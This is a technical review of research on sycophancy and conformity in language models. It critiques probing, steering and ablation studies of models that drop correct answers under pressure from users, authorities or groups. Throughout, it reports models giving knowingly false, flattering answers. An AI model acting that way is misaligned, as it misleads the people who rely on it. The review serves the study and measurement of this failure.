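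Ablation and steering can disagree even when both work correctly, and *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) treats their effects as separate causal properties. For example, if the output is max(x, y) and both x and y are 1, ablating x changes nothing because y is still 1. If both are 0, adding 1 to x changes the output. With min(x, y), the ablation changes the output and the addition doesn't.

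Swapping replaces the component along u with its value from another real prompt, which avoids choosing an arbitrary strength. The two prompts should differ only in the concept. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of models that process speech, first added an average direction for tone of voice and then confirmed the effect by inserting whole activations from matched recordings. Whole activations are natural, but they also carry information besides the concept. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, inserting them flipped every answer, which showed that the model used something at that layer, but not necessarily the truth direction.

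The effect of a swap also depends on the layer. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) swapped emotional information that probes could read but that lay outside the directions the model uses to choose its answer. In one model, the effect was near zero at layer 16, peaked at layer 20 and then weakened. Even at layer 20, the swap rarely changed the answer.

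### What to compare an intervention with

The usual control for steering is a random direction of equal length. *Don't Ask* steered two Llama models along probe directions for moods such as happiness, and measured how the models rated their own mood. It repeated this with 20 random directions. In four of eight cases, the probe direction had a larger effect than all 20 random directions, which gives a p-value of just under 0.05 in each of those cases.

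Random directions are a poor control for ablation. On average, projecting out a random direction in 4,096 dimensions removes 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, while projecting out a fitted direction may remove hundreds of times as much. Ablating the fitted direction could do more damage simply because it removes more. Directions fitted to permuted labels are a fairer control because they tend to follow the directions in which activations vary most. The researcher should also report how much each ablation changes the activations.

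Neither control rules out a neighbouring concept. To do that, the researcher has to intervene on the directions for rival concepts, such as disagreement, uncertainty or a change of topic, and check whether they have the same effect. The researcher should also test a direction that merely favours the answer. For example, one can subtract the output vector for "Canberra" from the one for "Sydney". Adding a large enough multiple of the result at the last layer will make the model give "Sydney" a higher probability than "Canberra", even though this direction doesn't represent social pressure.

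Fluency checks are necessary because a model that outputs gibberish has stopped agreeing with the user, and a sycophancy test can count that as success. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) steered four feedforward layers of Llama-3.2-3B at once, which lowered the accuracy of the model's first answers, given before any user challenge, from 51.8% to 41.5%. Steering several layers also produced replies such as "Einstein, but Einstein...". In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) guard against this problem by requiring coherent output before they count an effect. They split activations into many candidate features and found that the features most aligned with a truth probe were not necessarily the ones that changed the model's answers.

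A model's output can stay fluent and still change in an unwanted way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, removing language directions seemed to improve the models' reasoning, but the gains usually came when the models had abandoned the language the user had requested. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) steered a web-browsing model away from inventing page elements, and counted both the errors steering fixed and the correct answers it broke. The same vector consistently performed differently when the prompt's format changed, so it wasn't a pure "invention" direction.

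### Removing one concept and leaving the rest

Ablations that remove a concept more thoroughly tend to do more damage to related concepts. Canby and colleagues (2025), whom Klein cites, describe this trade-off and call the thoroughness of the removal "completeness".

If two concepts' unit vectors have a cosine of c, ablating one removes a share c² of the other's squared length. In Klein's restaurant reviews, the service and food directions had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, so ablating service would also remove 42% to 69% of the food direction's squared length. If the model's output then changed, either concept could be responsible. Repeated removal, as in Elazar and colleagues' method, makes the cause harder to identify because each round removes another direction.

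A partial ablation, h − λ(h·u)u with λ below 1, does less damage but is reversible. *Beyond Accuracy* points out that a linear probe can therefore, in principle, separate the groups as well afterwards as before. A researcher can plot how the output, a retrained probe's score for the target, and retrained probes' scores for its neighbours change with the number of directions removed. If the output changes only once the neighbours' scores also fall, the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the target.

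### Two attempts to steer sycophancy

Genadi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions and then expressed doubt about the answers, with replies such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They measured sycophancy as the share of initially correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones.

On Gemma, linear probes for sycophancy reached 99.6% accuracy in the residual stream and 97.3% in the feedforward networks, while only a few attention heads in the middle layers had high accuracy. These figures may overstate how well the probes detect sycophancy, because the probes could be separating the replies by their wording. The paper's example pair is identical up to the model's second reply, where the sycophantic version starts with "You are absolutely correct to question me!"

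Steering worked best in those few heads:

| Intervention | Sycophancy rate, Gemma | Sycophancy rate, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random direction, feedforward networks | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Probe direction, feedforward networks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
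| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

On Llama, a random direction lowered the rate as much as the feedforward probe did. Without that control, the probe's seven-point reduction would look like a partial success. Only the attention-head result on Llama clearly beats its control. If the test set had 164 questions, which fits the percentages, Gemma's fall from 40.7% to 34.4% is a change from 35 flips in 86 answers to 31 in 90, which could easily be chance.

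Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested whether a direction that reduces sycophancy also reduces justified agreement. For example, he told Llama-3-8B-Instruct that cats are better than dogs and, separately, that dogs are better than cats. He classed seven topics as sycophantic because the model usually agreed with both positions. He also included facts, such as the Earth being round. His steering vector was the average activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed.

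Steering reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, from a baseline of 93%, but it also reduced agreement with true statements by 14%, from a baseline of 96%. When Buchan removed the instruction to chat like a friend, even weaker steering lowered agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. So the vector doesn't represent sycophancy specifically. A test that used only false statements would have missed this, because the model rarely agreed with them before steering.

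Buchan infers from the similar baselines that the vector does not push equally against all agreement, but an equal push could also produce the pattern he saw, because agreement rates near 100% can correspond to very different log-odds. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are 3 for a question about cats and 8 for one about the Earth, which correspond to 95.3% and 99.97% agreement. Twenty samples per statement can't reliably distinguish these rates. If steering subtracts 5 from both log-odds, agreement falls to 12% for the cat question but only to 95% for the Earth question. Comparing the logits of "yes" and "no" would test whether the push is equal.

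He also reports that the two kinds of agreement occupy different subspaces, although the steering vector overlaps equally with both. He calls the difference between the two kinds readable but not writable, at least with this kind of vector. The failure to steer selectively is clear, but the evidence for readability is weaker. Sycophantic agreement was mostly about pets, seasons and drinks, while factual agreement was about science and history. The random splits he used for comparison would have mixed these subjects, so the subspaces may reflect differences in subject rather than in kind of agreement.

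A vector can also steer a model even when decoding it directly fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found vectors that made models perform a task with over 90% accuracy but gave incoherent words when the researchers converted them directly into next-token predictions. A trained probe might read these vectors better.

### When steering is unreliable

Steering can have the intended effect on average but no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts. Braun studied this in Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. He found that two properties of a steering vector predict its reliability. One is how closely the individual activation differences used to compute the vector agree, and the other is how far apart the positive and negative activations lie along it relative to their spread.

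This is consistent with the cases where a concept could be decoded but steering failed. A logistic-regression probe can separate two groups using small differences in many entries, but the groups separate along the difference-of-means vector only if they are far apart on average in the direction the researcher pushes. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is too simple an approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. His evidence is a correlation across behaviours, so another property of the datasets could explain both the geometry and the failures.

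Both predictors take little compute and can be calculated before steering. For social force, a researcher would calculate them separately for authorities, groups and insistent users, then steer the model and report the average effect along with the share of prompts on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. If the activation differences point in different directions across prompts, fitting a new vector to each question may improve the results, but the researcher could then no longer claim that one direction represents social force.

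### Why successful steering doesn't identify a concept

Many vectors can produce the same behaviour. A model might stop deferring to a user because the vector makes it more confident, more argumentative or less attentive to the user's message. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe trained on a model's successes and failures may detect only which output the model is already set to produce. Yu and colleagues' correctness vector mostly strengthened whichever answer was already more likely, even when that answer was wrong.

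An intervention can also activate a pathway that is inactive on real prompts, a problem Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in 2023. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for pressured prompts and −1 for neutral ones, but later layers don't use it. The second entry strongly affects the output but is 0 for both kinds of prompt. Neither entry explains how pressure changes the output.

Suppose we now swap the component along u = (1, 1)/√2 from a pressured prompt, (1, 0), into a neutral one, (−1, 0). The difference between the activations is (2, 0), and its component along u is (1, 1). Adding this to the neutral activation gives (0, 1). The second entry is now 1, which it never was on a real prompt, and the output changes. Swapping either entry alone would have had no effect. Ablation has the same problem, since removing the component along u from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5).

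Wu and colleagues replied that Makelov and colleagues' criterion also rules out explanations that most people would find acceptable, and that the illusions they found in practice came from how they trained and tested their subspaces. Some of this dispute is about what to call an illusion, but the toy example is valid whichever side is right. A researcher can check for an illusion by splitting u into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't, then swapping each separately. They can also check whether the new activation resembles those on real prompts. These checks matter most for directions that an algorithm selected for their effect on the output, such as the subspace in *When and How Long?* In the toy example, a difference-of-means vector would point along the first entry, and swapping along it would correctly show no effect.

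The judge of the output can introduce its own error. *Don't Ask* validated its mood probes by asking another language model which of two steered replies sounded happier, more interested and so on. The judge picked the expected reply 63% to 97% of the time. But the probes came from replies that the models wrote under instructions to be happy or sad, so the labels and the judge's choices probably both depend on the assumption that happiness means cheerful wording, and agreement between them can't test it. When the models rated their own moods, the rating for a mood followed that mood's probe most closely in only 9 of 32 cases.

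A researcher can check compliance without a judge, but many directions other than social force could change it.

### What a mechanistic claim adds

A mechanistic claim explains how the direction gets its value and how it changes the answer. The first half is fairly easy to investigate, because the residual stream is a sum. If o₁, o₂ and so on are the vectors that the embedding and the earlier components added, then

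h·u = o₁·u + o₂·u + …

If pressure raises the score by 4 and one attention head accounts for 3 of that, the head is the main source of the increase. The researcher can check this by replacing the head's output with its output on a neutral prompt, which should lower the score by about 3. To find which later components use the direction, the researcher removes it from the input of one component at a time and leaves it in place for the others. The answer should change only if that component uses the direction.

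*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) partly tested whether a model uses a sycophancy direction. It found that 2,998 connections between components, about 4% of the candidates, carried most of the effect of a sycophancy steering vector. Removing them blocked the effect. Random sets of matched connections neither carried most of the effect nor blocked it when removed. However, when a prompt made the model sycophantic without steering, its behaviour depended on more than this direction, so the connections explain only part of how sycophancy normally arises.

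Labeling a component requires as much evidence as labeling a direction. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) argues that some attention heads linked to sycophancy in an earlier study probably track truth instead, because that study found them by contrasting correct with incorrect opinions. A head that carries the user's opinion should respond the same way whether the opinion is right or wrong.

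A mechanism earns support by predicting results on new prompts where rival explanations predict something else. Suppose the model has answered "Canberra" and the user then replies. Three accounts of what happens next make these predictions for the log-odds of Sydney over Canberra:

| User's reply | The model copies any answer in the prompt | A challenge lowers confidence in the first answer | The model gives weight to asserted answers |
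|---|---|---|---|
| "My professor says it's Sydney." | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| "My professor lives in Sydney." | Rise | No change | No change |
| "I don't think that's right." | No change | Rise | No change |

The first reply can't separate the accounts, though most experiments on social pressure would use one like it. The other two can, and they can also test individual components. A head that copies answers should write "Sydney" into the residual stream after the second reply but not after the third. Genadi and colleagues challenged their models without naming an alternative, as in the third reply, so copying the user's answer can't explain the changes they saw. But the heads they found may have no role when a user does name an answer. A researcher would have to show that the same components are responsible for both cases before calling both "social force".

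## Auditing the claim that social force overcomes knowledge

Zhang and Chen define sycophancy as giving in to a single authoritative user and conformity as giving in to three agents who agree with each other. They explain both the same way, arguing that the model complies because a social signal outweighs its knowledge.

Their 2,995 questions come from two multiple-choice exams for language models, MMLU (2,000 questions) and the harder MMLU-Pro (995). They chose questions that models could answer correctly without pressure, but not so easily that no cue could change the answer. They then suggested a wrong answer, which they call the lie, in a mild or an aggressive tone. From the logits L they calculated two quantities:

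S = L(lie | social prompt) − L(lie | neutral prompt)

I = L(true | neutral prompt) − L(lie | neutral prompt)

Zhang and Chen represent social force by S, the amount by which the social cue raises the wrong answer's logit. They represent knowledge by I, the model's preference for the correct answer when nobody suggests another. They hypothesize that the model complies when S is greater than I.

For three models, they plotted questions by S and I and marked whether the model complied. They then fitted a linear support vector machine, which finds the straight line that separates two groups with the widest margin while tolerating some points on the wrong side.

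| Model | Fitted boundary | Accuracy | Points on or inside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | S = 1.570I − 1.525 | 86.0% | 33.9% |
| InternLM3-8B | S = 0.870I − 7.036 | 89.9% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | S = 1.156I − 2.179 | 72.6% | 63.1% |

Zhang and Chen conclude that compliance is a deterministic result of two vectors competing. They offer two further pieces of evidence that sycophancy and conformity share a mechanism. Across 15 models, the rates of the two behaviours are correlated (R² = 0.31, p = 0.03). In two-dimensional plots of three models' activations, both kinds of pressure also shift the average activation away from that of the neutral prompts in similar directions, which they call a shared "compliance subspace". The limitations they mention are the fixed datasets, the explicit wording of the cues and the focus on standard transformer models.

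### The outcome is part of the measurement

The wrong answer's neutral logit appears in both S and I, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other (own calculation, like the rest of the algebra below):

S − I = L(lie | social) − L(true | neutral)

If the contest is between these two answers, the model complies when L(lie | social) is greater than L(true | social). Let T be the change in the true answer's logit, L(true | social) − L(true | neutral). Then

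S − I = [L(lie | social) − L(true | social)] + T

The expression in brackets is positive exactly when the model complies. The rule "S exceeds I" therefore predicts the outcome from the outcome itself, and can be wrong only when T is large enough to reverse the sign. The 86% accuracy mainly shows that T is usually smaller than the gap between the two answers.

A second problem is that S compares raw logits from different prompts. Adding the same number to every logit on one prompt doesn't change the probabilities. Suppose a neutral prompt gives Canberra a logit of 12 and Sydney 10, and a user's remark raises every logit by 3, to 15 and 13 for these two. The model is as likely to answer "Canberra" as before. But S is 3 and I is 2, so the rule counts this as social force overcoming knowledge.

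The fitted boundaries suggest that this matters in practice. The model complies when S − I is greater than T, so the intercept of the boundary partly reflects the typical value of T, including any number added to all the logits. Zhang and Chen interpret InternLM3's intercept of −7.036 as a "safety zone" in which weak social signals fail to override knowledge, but a negative intercept makes compliance easier. For a neutral prompt, S is 0 by definition and the model prefers the correct answer whenever I is positive, yet InternLM3's boundary would classify the prompt as compliance for every I from 0 to 8.1.

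The obvious repair is to use the log-odds of the two answers, because any number added to both logits cancels. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), a study of models that reason step by step, takes this approach and predicts the logarithm of P(correct)/P(suggested wrong answer) from activations. With log-odds, the social force becomes

S′ = [L(lie | social) − L(true | social)] − [L(lie | neutral) − L(true | neutral)]

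The second bracket equals −I, so S′ − I equals L(lie | social) − L(true | social). "S′ exceeds I" now means the same thing as "the model complies". Fixing the measurement of social force therefore turns the hypothesis into a tautology, which would hold for every question and any model, including one that produced random logits.

The formula also contains no vectors, since S and I are differences between single numbers. A straight line in a plot of two numbers is not evidence that the model adds two vectors in its activations.

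### What random logits would score

The original rule can be tested on logits with no competition between them. Suppose L(lie | social) and L(true | neutral) are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and T is independent of both, with mean 0 and standard deviation kσ. The cue then has no tendency to favour either answer. The rule uses the sign of S − I, while compliance depends on the sign of S − I − T. Both quantities are normal with mean 0, and their correlation is ρ = √(2/(2 + k²)), so they have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π.

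In this null model, the wrong answer's logit under pressure is independent of the question's neutral logits, which is unrealistic. A second null model starts with two independent neutral logits and adds a separate random change to each. For questions where I is positive, the table compares the rule's accuracy with that of always guessing the more common outcome. This restriction doesn't change the rule's accuracy, because both null models are symmetric.

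| Standard deviation of the random change | First null: S = I | First null: common outcome | Second null: S = I | Second null: common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 89% | 66% | 90% | 85% |
| σ | 80% | 63% | 83% | 75% |
| 2σ | 70% | 59% | 78% | 65% |

The published accuracies of 73% to 90% fall within the range that random numbers produce. Zhang and Chen also fitted the slope and intercept of each line, so their lines can fit the data more closely than the rule S = I can. They report no test on held-out questions, though a line has too few parameters to overfit thousands of points by much.

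The more serious omission is how often each model complied. If InternLM3 complied on 85% of the prompts, always predicting compliance would be 85% accurate, and its boundary would add only five percentage points. If it complied on half of them, the boundary would add 40. Readers need this baseline to judge how much the boundary adds, though neither result would establish that social force and knowledge compete.

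### The evidence for a shared mechanism

The correlation between sycophancy and conformity is not as strong as Zhang and Chen say. Its R² of 0.31 leaves 69% of the variance unexplained. With 15 models, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.06 to 0.83 (own calculation), and models from the same family are not independent observations. Differences in confidence could also produce the correlation, because models that are less sure of their answers will probably give in more often to any suggestion, whatever the mechanism.

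The evidence from the activations is that the sycophancy and conformity shifts form acute angles in two-dimensional plots. Zhang and Chen give no cosines. Both shifts start from the same neutral average, so noise alone can produce an angle of about 60 degrees. The plot for InternLM3 is the least convincing, because Zhang and Chen describe the sycophancy prompts as moving mainly along the first axis and the conformity prompts mainly along the second. They still count this as similarity because the angle is acute.

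Another of their results suggests a difference between the two behaviours. At the same level of confidence in its answer, Qwen2.5-7B was much more likely to give in to a group than to a single user. A shared mechanism could still respond more strongly to groups, but that would not mean a model vulnerable to one kind of pressure is "inherently vulnerable" to the other.

### A prediction that could fail

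The idea of a social force does have testable content if the force is a property of the cue and stays the same across questions. A researcher can estimate it on some questions and use it to predict the model's log-odds on others. Let y be the log-odds of the suggested wrong answer over the correct one. The prediction is

y(question, cue) = y(question, neutral) + force(cue)

The table compares two hypothetical models. In the first, a professor's suggestion always raises y by 2. In the second, the suggestion sets y to 2, regardless of its earlier value.

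| Question | Neutral y | y with the cue, constant force | y with the cue, prior preference ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | −5 | −3 | 2 |
| 4, held out | −8 | −6 | 2 |

From the first three questions, the estimated force is 2 for the first model and (3 + 5 + 7)/3 = 5 for the second. For the fourth question, these estimates predict −6 for the first model, which is correct, and −3 for the second, which is wrong by 5. The second prediction also implies that the model resists, when it actually complies. The rule "S′ exceeds I" classifies all eight outcomes correctly, so its accuracy doesn't distinguish a model in which knowledge resists pressure from one in which knowledge plays no part.

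The size of the failure is the interaction between cue and question, or how far each question's shift differs from the cue's average shift. Researchers should decide in advance how large an interaction is acceptable. As in the earlier comparisons, they need several wordings of each prompt, and separate neutral measurements for the starting value and the shift. They should also predict y from the neutral prompt alone and from the cue alone. The model of competing forces has no practical advantage unless adding the force predicts y better than both of these baselines on new questions.

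A successful prediction still wouldn't show that the force is social. In the earlier example, where a user says the capital is Sydney, Bayes' rule raised the log-odds by 0.98 for both the confident and the unsure model. A listener who treats suggestions as evidence from a source of fixed reliability would therefore pass this test perfectly.

### Looking for an authority vector

If a cue's force is constant, a single vector might reproduce it. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, looked for such a vector using questions from American medical licensing exams. They followed each question with a hint that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician thought a particular wrong answer was correct. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's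 hint cut accuracy to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B. Hints from less senior people reduced accuracy less.

At a late layer, Joswin and colleagues then subtracted the last-token activation without the hint from the one with the physician's hint, and added the difference to the activation without the hint. Adding a question's own difference vector reproduced 63–82% of the changed answers, but adding the average over all questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random vector. They conclude that the authority signal depends on the question and is not a general instruction to trust the hint.

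Both figures are less informative than they look. If h is the original activation and h′ is the hinted one, the per-question experiment computes h + (h′ − h) = h′, which replaces one activation with the other. A high success rate shows that most of the information about the new answer is present at that token and layer, but it does not show whether authority acts by addition.

The average vector was unlikely to work because it was added to a prompt with no hint, so a vector that means "trust the hint" would have nothing to act on. To produce the hinted answer, the vector would have to encode the hinted letter, but that information would largely cancel in the average, as in the earlier example of an authority who recommends A and B equally often. Computing separate averages for hints of A, B, C and D would be a fairer test.

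Joswin and colleagues ran another experiment that avoids this objection. For each question, they subtracted the activation for the first-year student's hint from the activation for the physician's hint, and added the difference to prompts that already contained a hint from a student or a resident. Each question's own vector lowered accuracy towards the level seen with the physician's hint, but the average vector again had almost no effect. This is better evidence against a common authority vector at that layer. A common vector could still exist earlier in the network, because they chose the layer where the hinted answer overtakes the correct one, and earlier layers may already have determined how much the hint affects the answer.

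Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, did find an average vector that changed models' answers. Their cue attributes an answer to "the verified source". They averaged the effects of endorsing the correct answer and endorsing the wrong one, which should cancel much of what is specific to either. They then added the resulting direction to prompts without a source. In four of five model families, this changed 16–59% of correct answers to the wrong one. A direction fitted to shuffled labels had no effect beyond the baseline, and a factual note in the same format changed at most 2.9%. In the fifth model, Gemma-4, the direction changed 10.6% at its best setting but only 1.7% when they repeated the run.

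These rates are for the most effective layer and strength in each model, so they are probably somewhat high, though the controls make a chance result unlikely. The models, cues, layers and token positions all differ from those of Joswin and colleagues, so the failure of an average vector in one design is weak evidence that no general vector exists. But an average vector that changes 16% of the answers is also far from a constant force that explains all of them.

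### Did the hint erase the model's knowledge?

Joswin and colleagues claim that authority actively erases the correct answer from the model's activations, which is a stronger claim than Zhang and Chen's. They trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict the letter of the correct answer using activations from prompts without a hint. On questions where the physician's hint had changed the model's answer, the probes' accuracy on hinted activations fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 in the late layers, below the 0.25 expected from guessing. The probes continued to work on questions where the model resisted the hint.

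A probe that reads the letter the model is about to output would produce the same pattern. Without a hint, the models answered every question in both test groups correctly, so the correct letter and the output letter were the same. With the hint, the two letters differ whenever the model changed its answer and match whenever it resisted. The paper does not report whether the training questions were also limited to those the model got right. If they were, the probe could not have learned to tell the two letters apart. Even if they weren't, the models answered roughly 60% of all questions correctly, so the two letters would still have matched most of the time.

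Accuracy far below chance also counts against erasure in the ordinary sense, which would leave the probe at chance. Joswin and colleagues explain the low accuracy by saying that the hinted answer now occupies "the same subspace the probe learned to decode". The result is evidence of replacement in that subspace, but the correct answer may still be represented elsewhere. The nonlinear probe doesn't rule this out, because it was trained on the same unhinted activations and so couldn't learn a different arrangement in the hinted ones.

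A new probe trained on hinted prompts could settle whether the hint erases the correct answer. It should predict the correct letter on questions where the model gives the hinted one. Chance is one third instead of one quarter, because a probe that recognises the hinted letter can rule it out and guess among the other three. If well-trained probes can't beat chance at any later layer or token, erasure is a reasonable description. If they can, the hint has changed which answer the model gives without removing the correct one.

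One of the paper's examples favours the second possibility. For a question about a diabetic patient who had missed insulin for three days, Gemma's reasoning gave the correct changes in the patient's urine both with and without the physician's hint. With the hint, its final answer contradicted that reasoning. Other examples look more like damaged reasoning. In one, Qwen's explanation attributed a caramel-like smell to a different metabolic disease, which made the hinted treatment fit. A few selected examples can't establish how often either happens.

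*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) gave two models a choice between a false claim and its correction in a separate conversation, without the earlier argument. The models picked the correction over 98% of the time overall, and over 95% for claims they had accepted on the first turn. This rules out ignorance as the usual reason for giving in. But although the weights are the same in both conversations, the activations can differ, so the result can't show whether the correct answer was still present in the activations while the model was under pressure.

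### When authority makes almost no difference

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about authority. They placed a user's wrong opinion before MMLU questions and tested seven models with about 7 billion parameters each. On average, the models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time. Describing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert changed a model's rate by at most 4.4%. The main differences between the two designs are these:

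| | Wang and colleagues | Joswin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the suggestion | Before the question | After the question |
| Person who suggests the answer | The user, in the first person | Somebody else, in the third person |
| Levels of authority | Beginner to advanced | Medical student to physician |
| Field of expertise | Often unrelated to the question | Always medicine |
| Effect of higher authority | At most 4.4% | Large in all three models |

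Joswin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to three of these differences. They argue that job titles carry more authority than descriptions of skill, that a statistics beginner's opinion on quantum computing is a confusing cue, and that models may discount experts who vouch for themselves. The first two explanations are plausible, but the third conflicts with a result from Wang and colleagues, whose models gave in 13.6% more often when the same opinion was in the first person. Since the two studies differ in many ways at once, only an experiment that varies the features separately could identify the cause. Until then, any measurement of "the force of authority" applies only to the prompt design used to obtain it.

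Wang and colleagues attribute their result to models not encoding the user's expertise. As evidence, they report that the average activations for the three expertise levels have cosines of 0.90 to 0.997 with each other, and −0.955 to −0.998 with the average for an opinion without any expertise statement. They calculated these cosines after projecting the activations with principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the overall mean. If four groups are the same size, three with average p and the fourth with average q, subtracting the mean moves the three to (p − q)/4 and the fourth to −3(p − q)/4. The cosine between them is then exactly −1, however close p and q were. The prompts with expertise statements also share a sentence that the fourth prompt lacks. A probe trained to distinguish beginners from experts would better test whether the model encodes expertise, and it could well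 succeed even though expertise hardly affects the answers.

The intervention shows that the activation affects sycophancy, but shows little about how. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activation at layer 32 with the one from the prompt without an opinion reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse replacement raised it to 47%. Layer 32 is the model's last, where the activation already largely determines the next token, so replacing it is close to replacing the answer itself.

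### One kind of compliance or several

If authority, groups and insistent users all activate the same compliance mechanism, intervening on one kind of compliance should affect the others. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this with simple sums and facts. They separated sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim) from genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and from exaggerated praise. They kept only questions that the model answered confidently and consistently when the user made no claim, so ignorance is unlikely to explain its agreement with false claims.

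In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in early layers, 0.6 at layer 20 and 0.07 at layer 25. The direction for praise stayed below 0.2 with both. Averaged over layers in three models, steering along the direction for one behaviour changed that behaviour 7 to 37 times as much as it changed the most affected of the others. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the three behaviours separately and that each can be controlled independently.

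A simpler account fits the results for agreement. The activations were taken after the model's response, when sycophantic agreement has always produced a false statement and genuine agreement a true one. Suppose the later layers have one feature for agreeing with the user and another for truth, each equal to 1 or −1. Sycophantic agreement is then (1, −1) and genuine agreement is (1, 1). Subtracting the average of the other three combinations from each gives directions proportional to (1, −1) and (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0. If early layers contain only the agreement feature, both directions reduce to (1, 0) and have a cosine of 1. These two features therefore reproduce the change in the cosine without a feature for sycophancy.

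The steering results are also less decisive than the ratios make them look. Before steering, the model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Steering towards sycophantic agreement therefore couldn't raise genuine agreement, and steering away from genuine agreement could hardly lower sycophantic agreement. A single direction for agreeing with the user could have passed both tests.

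The experiment on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, has more room for change. Before steering, the model agreed with false claims (sycophantic agreement) in 49.8% of responses and showed genuine agreement in about 6%. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed the first rate by −4.5 or +2.9 points, depending on the sign, and the second by at most 0.2 points. Relative to the starting rates, sycophantic agreement changed about three times as much as genuine agreement, compared with the published ratio of 25.7. Steering along the genuine direction was more selective on this relative scale, changing genuine agreement by 15–19% and sycophantic agreement by 1% or less. The two behaviours seem partly separable, though Buchan's attempt to reduce only sycophantic agreement also reduced agreement with true statements.

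Whether to divide sycophancy further, into giving in on facts and giving in on opinions, depends on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* found that the steering vectors for the two had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B but −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on factual sycophancy reached an AUROC of 0.91 on opinion sycophancy in Gemma but only 0.61 in Llama. In Llama, steering with the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while steering with the factual vector changed it by 19. The paper warns that the two datasets may still differ in irrelevant ways, but both models received the same prompts, so differences in the prompts alone can't explain why the results differ between models.

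Two behaviours can also share a direction but need different cut-offs. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) trained a probe on prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer. It worked on new questions and a new dataset. When users challenged an answer afterwards or argued for their suggestion, its accuracy fell to 50–52%, but its AUROC was still 0.75 to 0.82. The probe still ranked responses fairly well, and only its cut-off was wrong. A study that reported only accuracy would have found no connection between these forms of influence.

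The clearest separation comes from Kumar and Chopra, who compared a verified source with a user claiming to be an expert, both endorsing the same wrong answer. They fitted a direction for each cue and removed one at a time. This is the change in compliance for Qwen3.5-27B, in percentage points:

| Direction removed | Compliance with the source | Compliance with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
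| User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| Assistant persona | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Two other model families showed the same preference for the matching cue. The result for a fourth, OLMo-2, was unclear because removing the assistant-persona direction reduced compliance with the source about as much as removing the source direction did.

This is good evidence against treating the two cues as interchangeable, but it doesn't exclude a shared mechanism later in the network. If a later layer responds to the sum of the two cues' effects, removing either direction would stop only its own cue's influence, even though both cues act through that layer. In Qwen3.5 the directions were removed at layer 5, where they may still mostly reflect the wording of the cues. Testing for a common mechanism would require blocking a later component and checking whether both effects disappear.

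### Pressure without evidence

Most of these studies use cues that also provide evidence. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tried to separate normative from informational influence by asking models to vote on whether to display an apple or a banana. They gave the model a private preference and told it that other people preferred the alternative. To vary the pressure, they told it either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see its vote. To vary the evidence, they told it that the others either had or had not inspected the room.

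A public ballot increased conformity in four of six models, and saying that the vote would count in a performance review increased it in five. The other voters' opinions were the same in each comparison, so extra evidence about the fruit can't explain the increase. The models may have inferred from the added sentence how a person in that position would behave. The design also can't show that pressure overcomes knowledge, because neither fruit is correct and the prompt supplied the preference. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in Zhang and Chen's main analysis, never conformed in these conditions.

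Bito and colleagues then calculated difference vectors for the public ballot and the better-informed voters in Llama-3.1-70B. The cosine between the vectors was negative up to about layer 25 and rose sharply in the last five layers. Each vector has its own baseline, which avoids the main bias in Zhang and Chen's plots. But each comes from a single contrast in wording, in one model and on one task, so the vectors may reflect the wording about ballots and rooms as much as the two kinds of influence. Bito and colleagues did not steer with or ablate either vector, and they describe their analysis as ongoing.

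### What remains of the claim

Social cues change models' answers. Kumar and Chopra found that a note from a verified source overturned 45–88% of correct answers in seven of eight models, while the eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers. Researchers can also steer some of these behaviours at least partly separately, and the evidence for this is strongest for sources and users.

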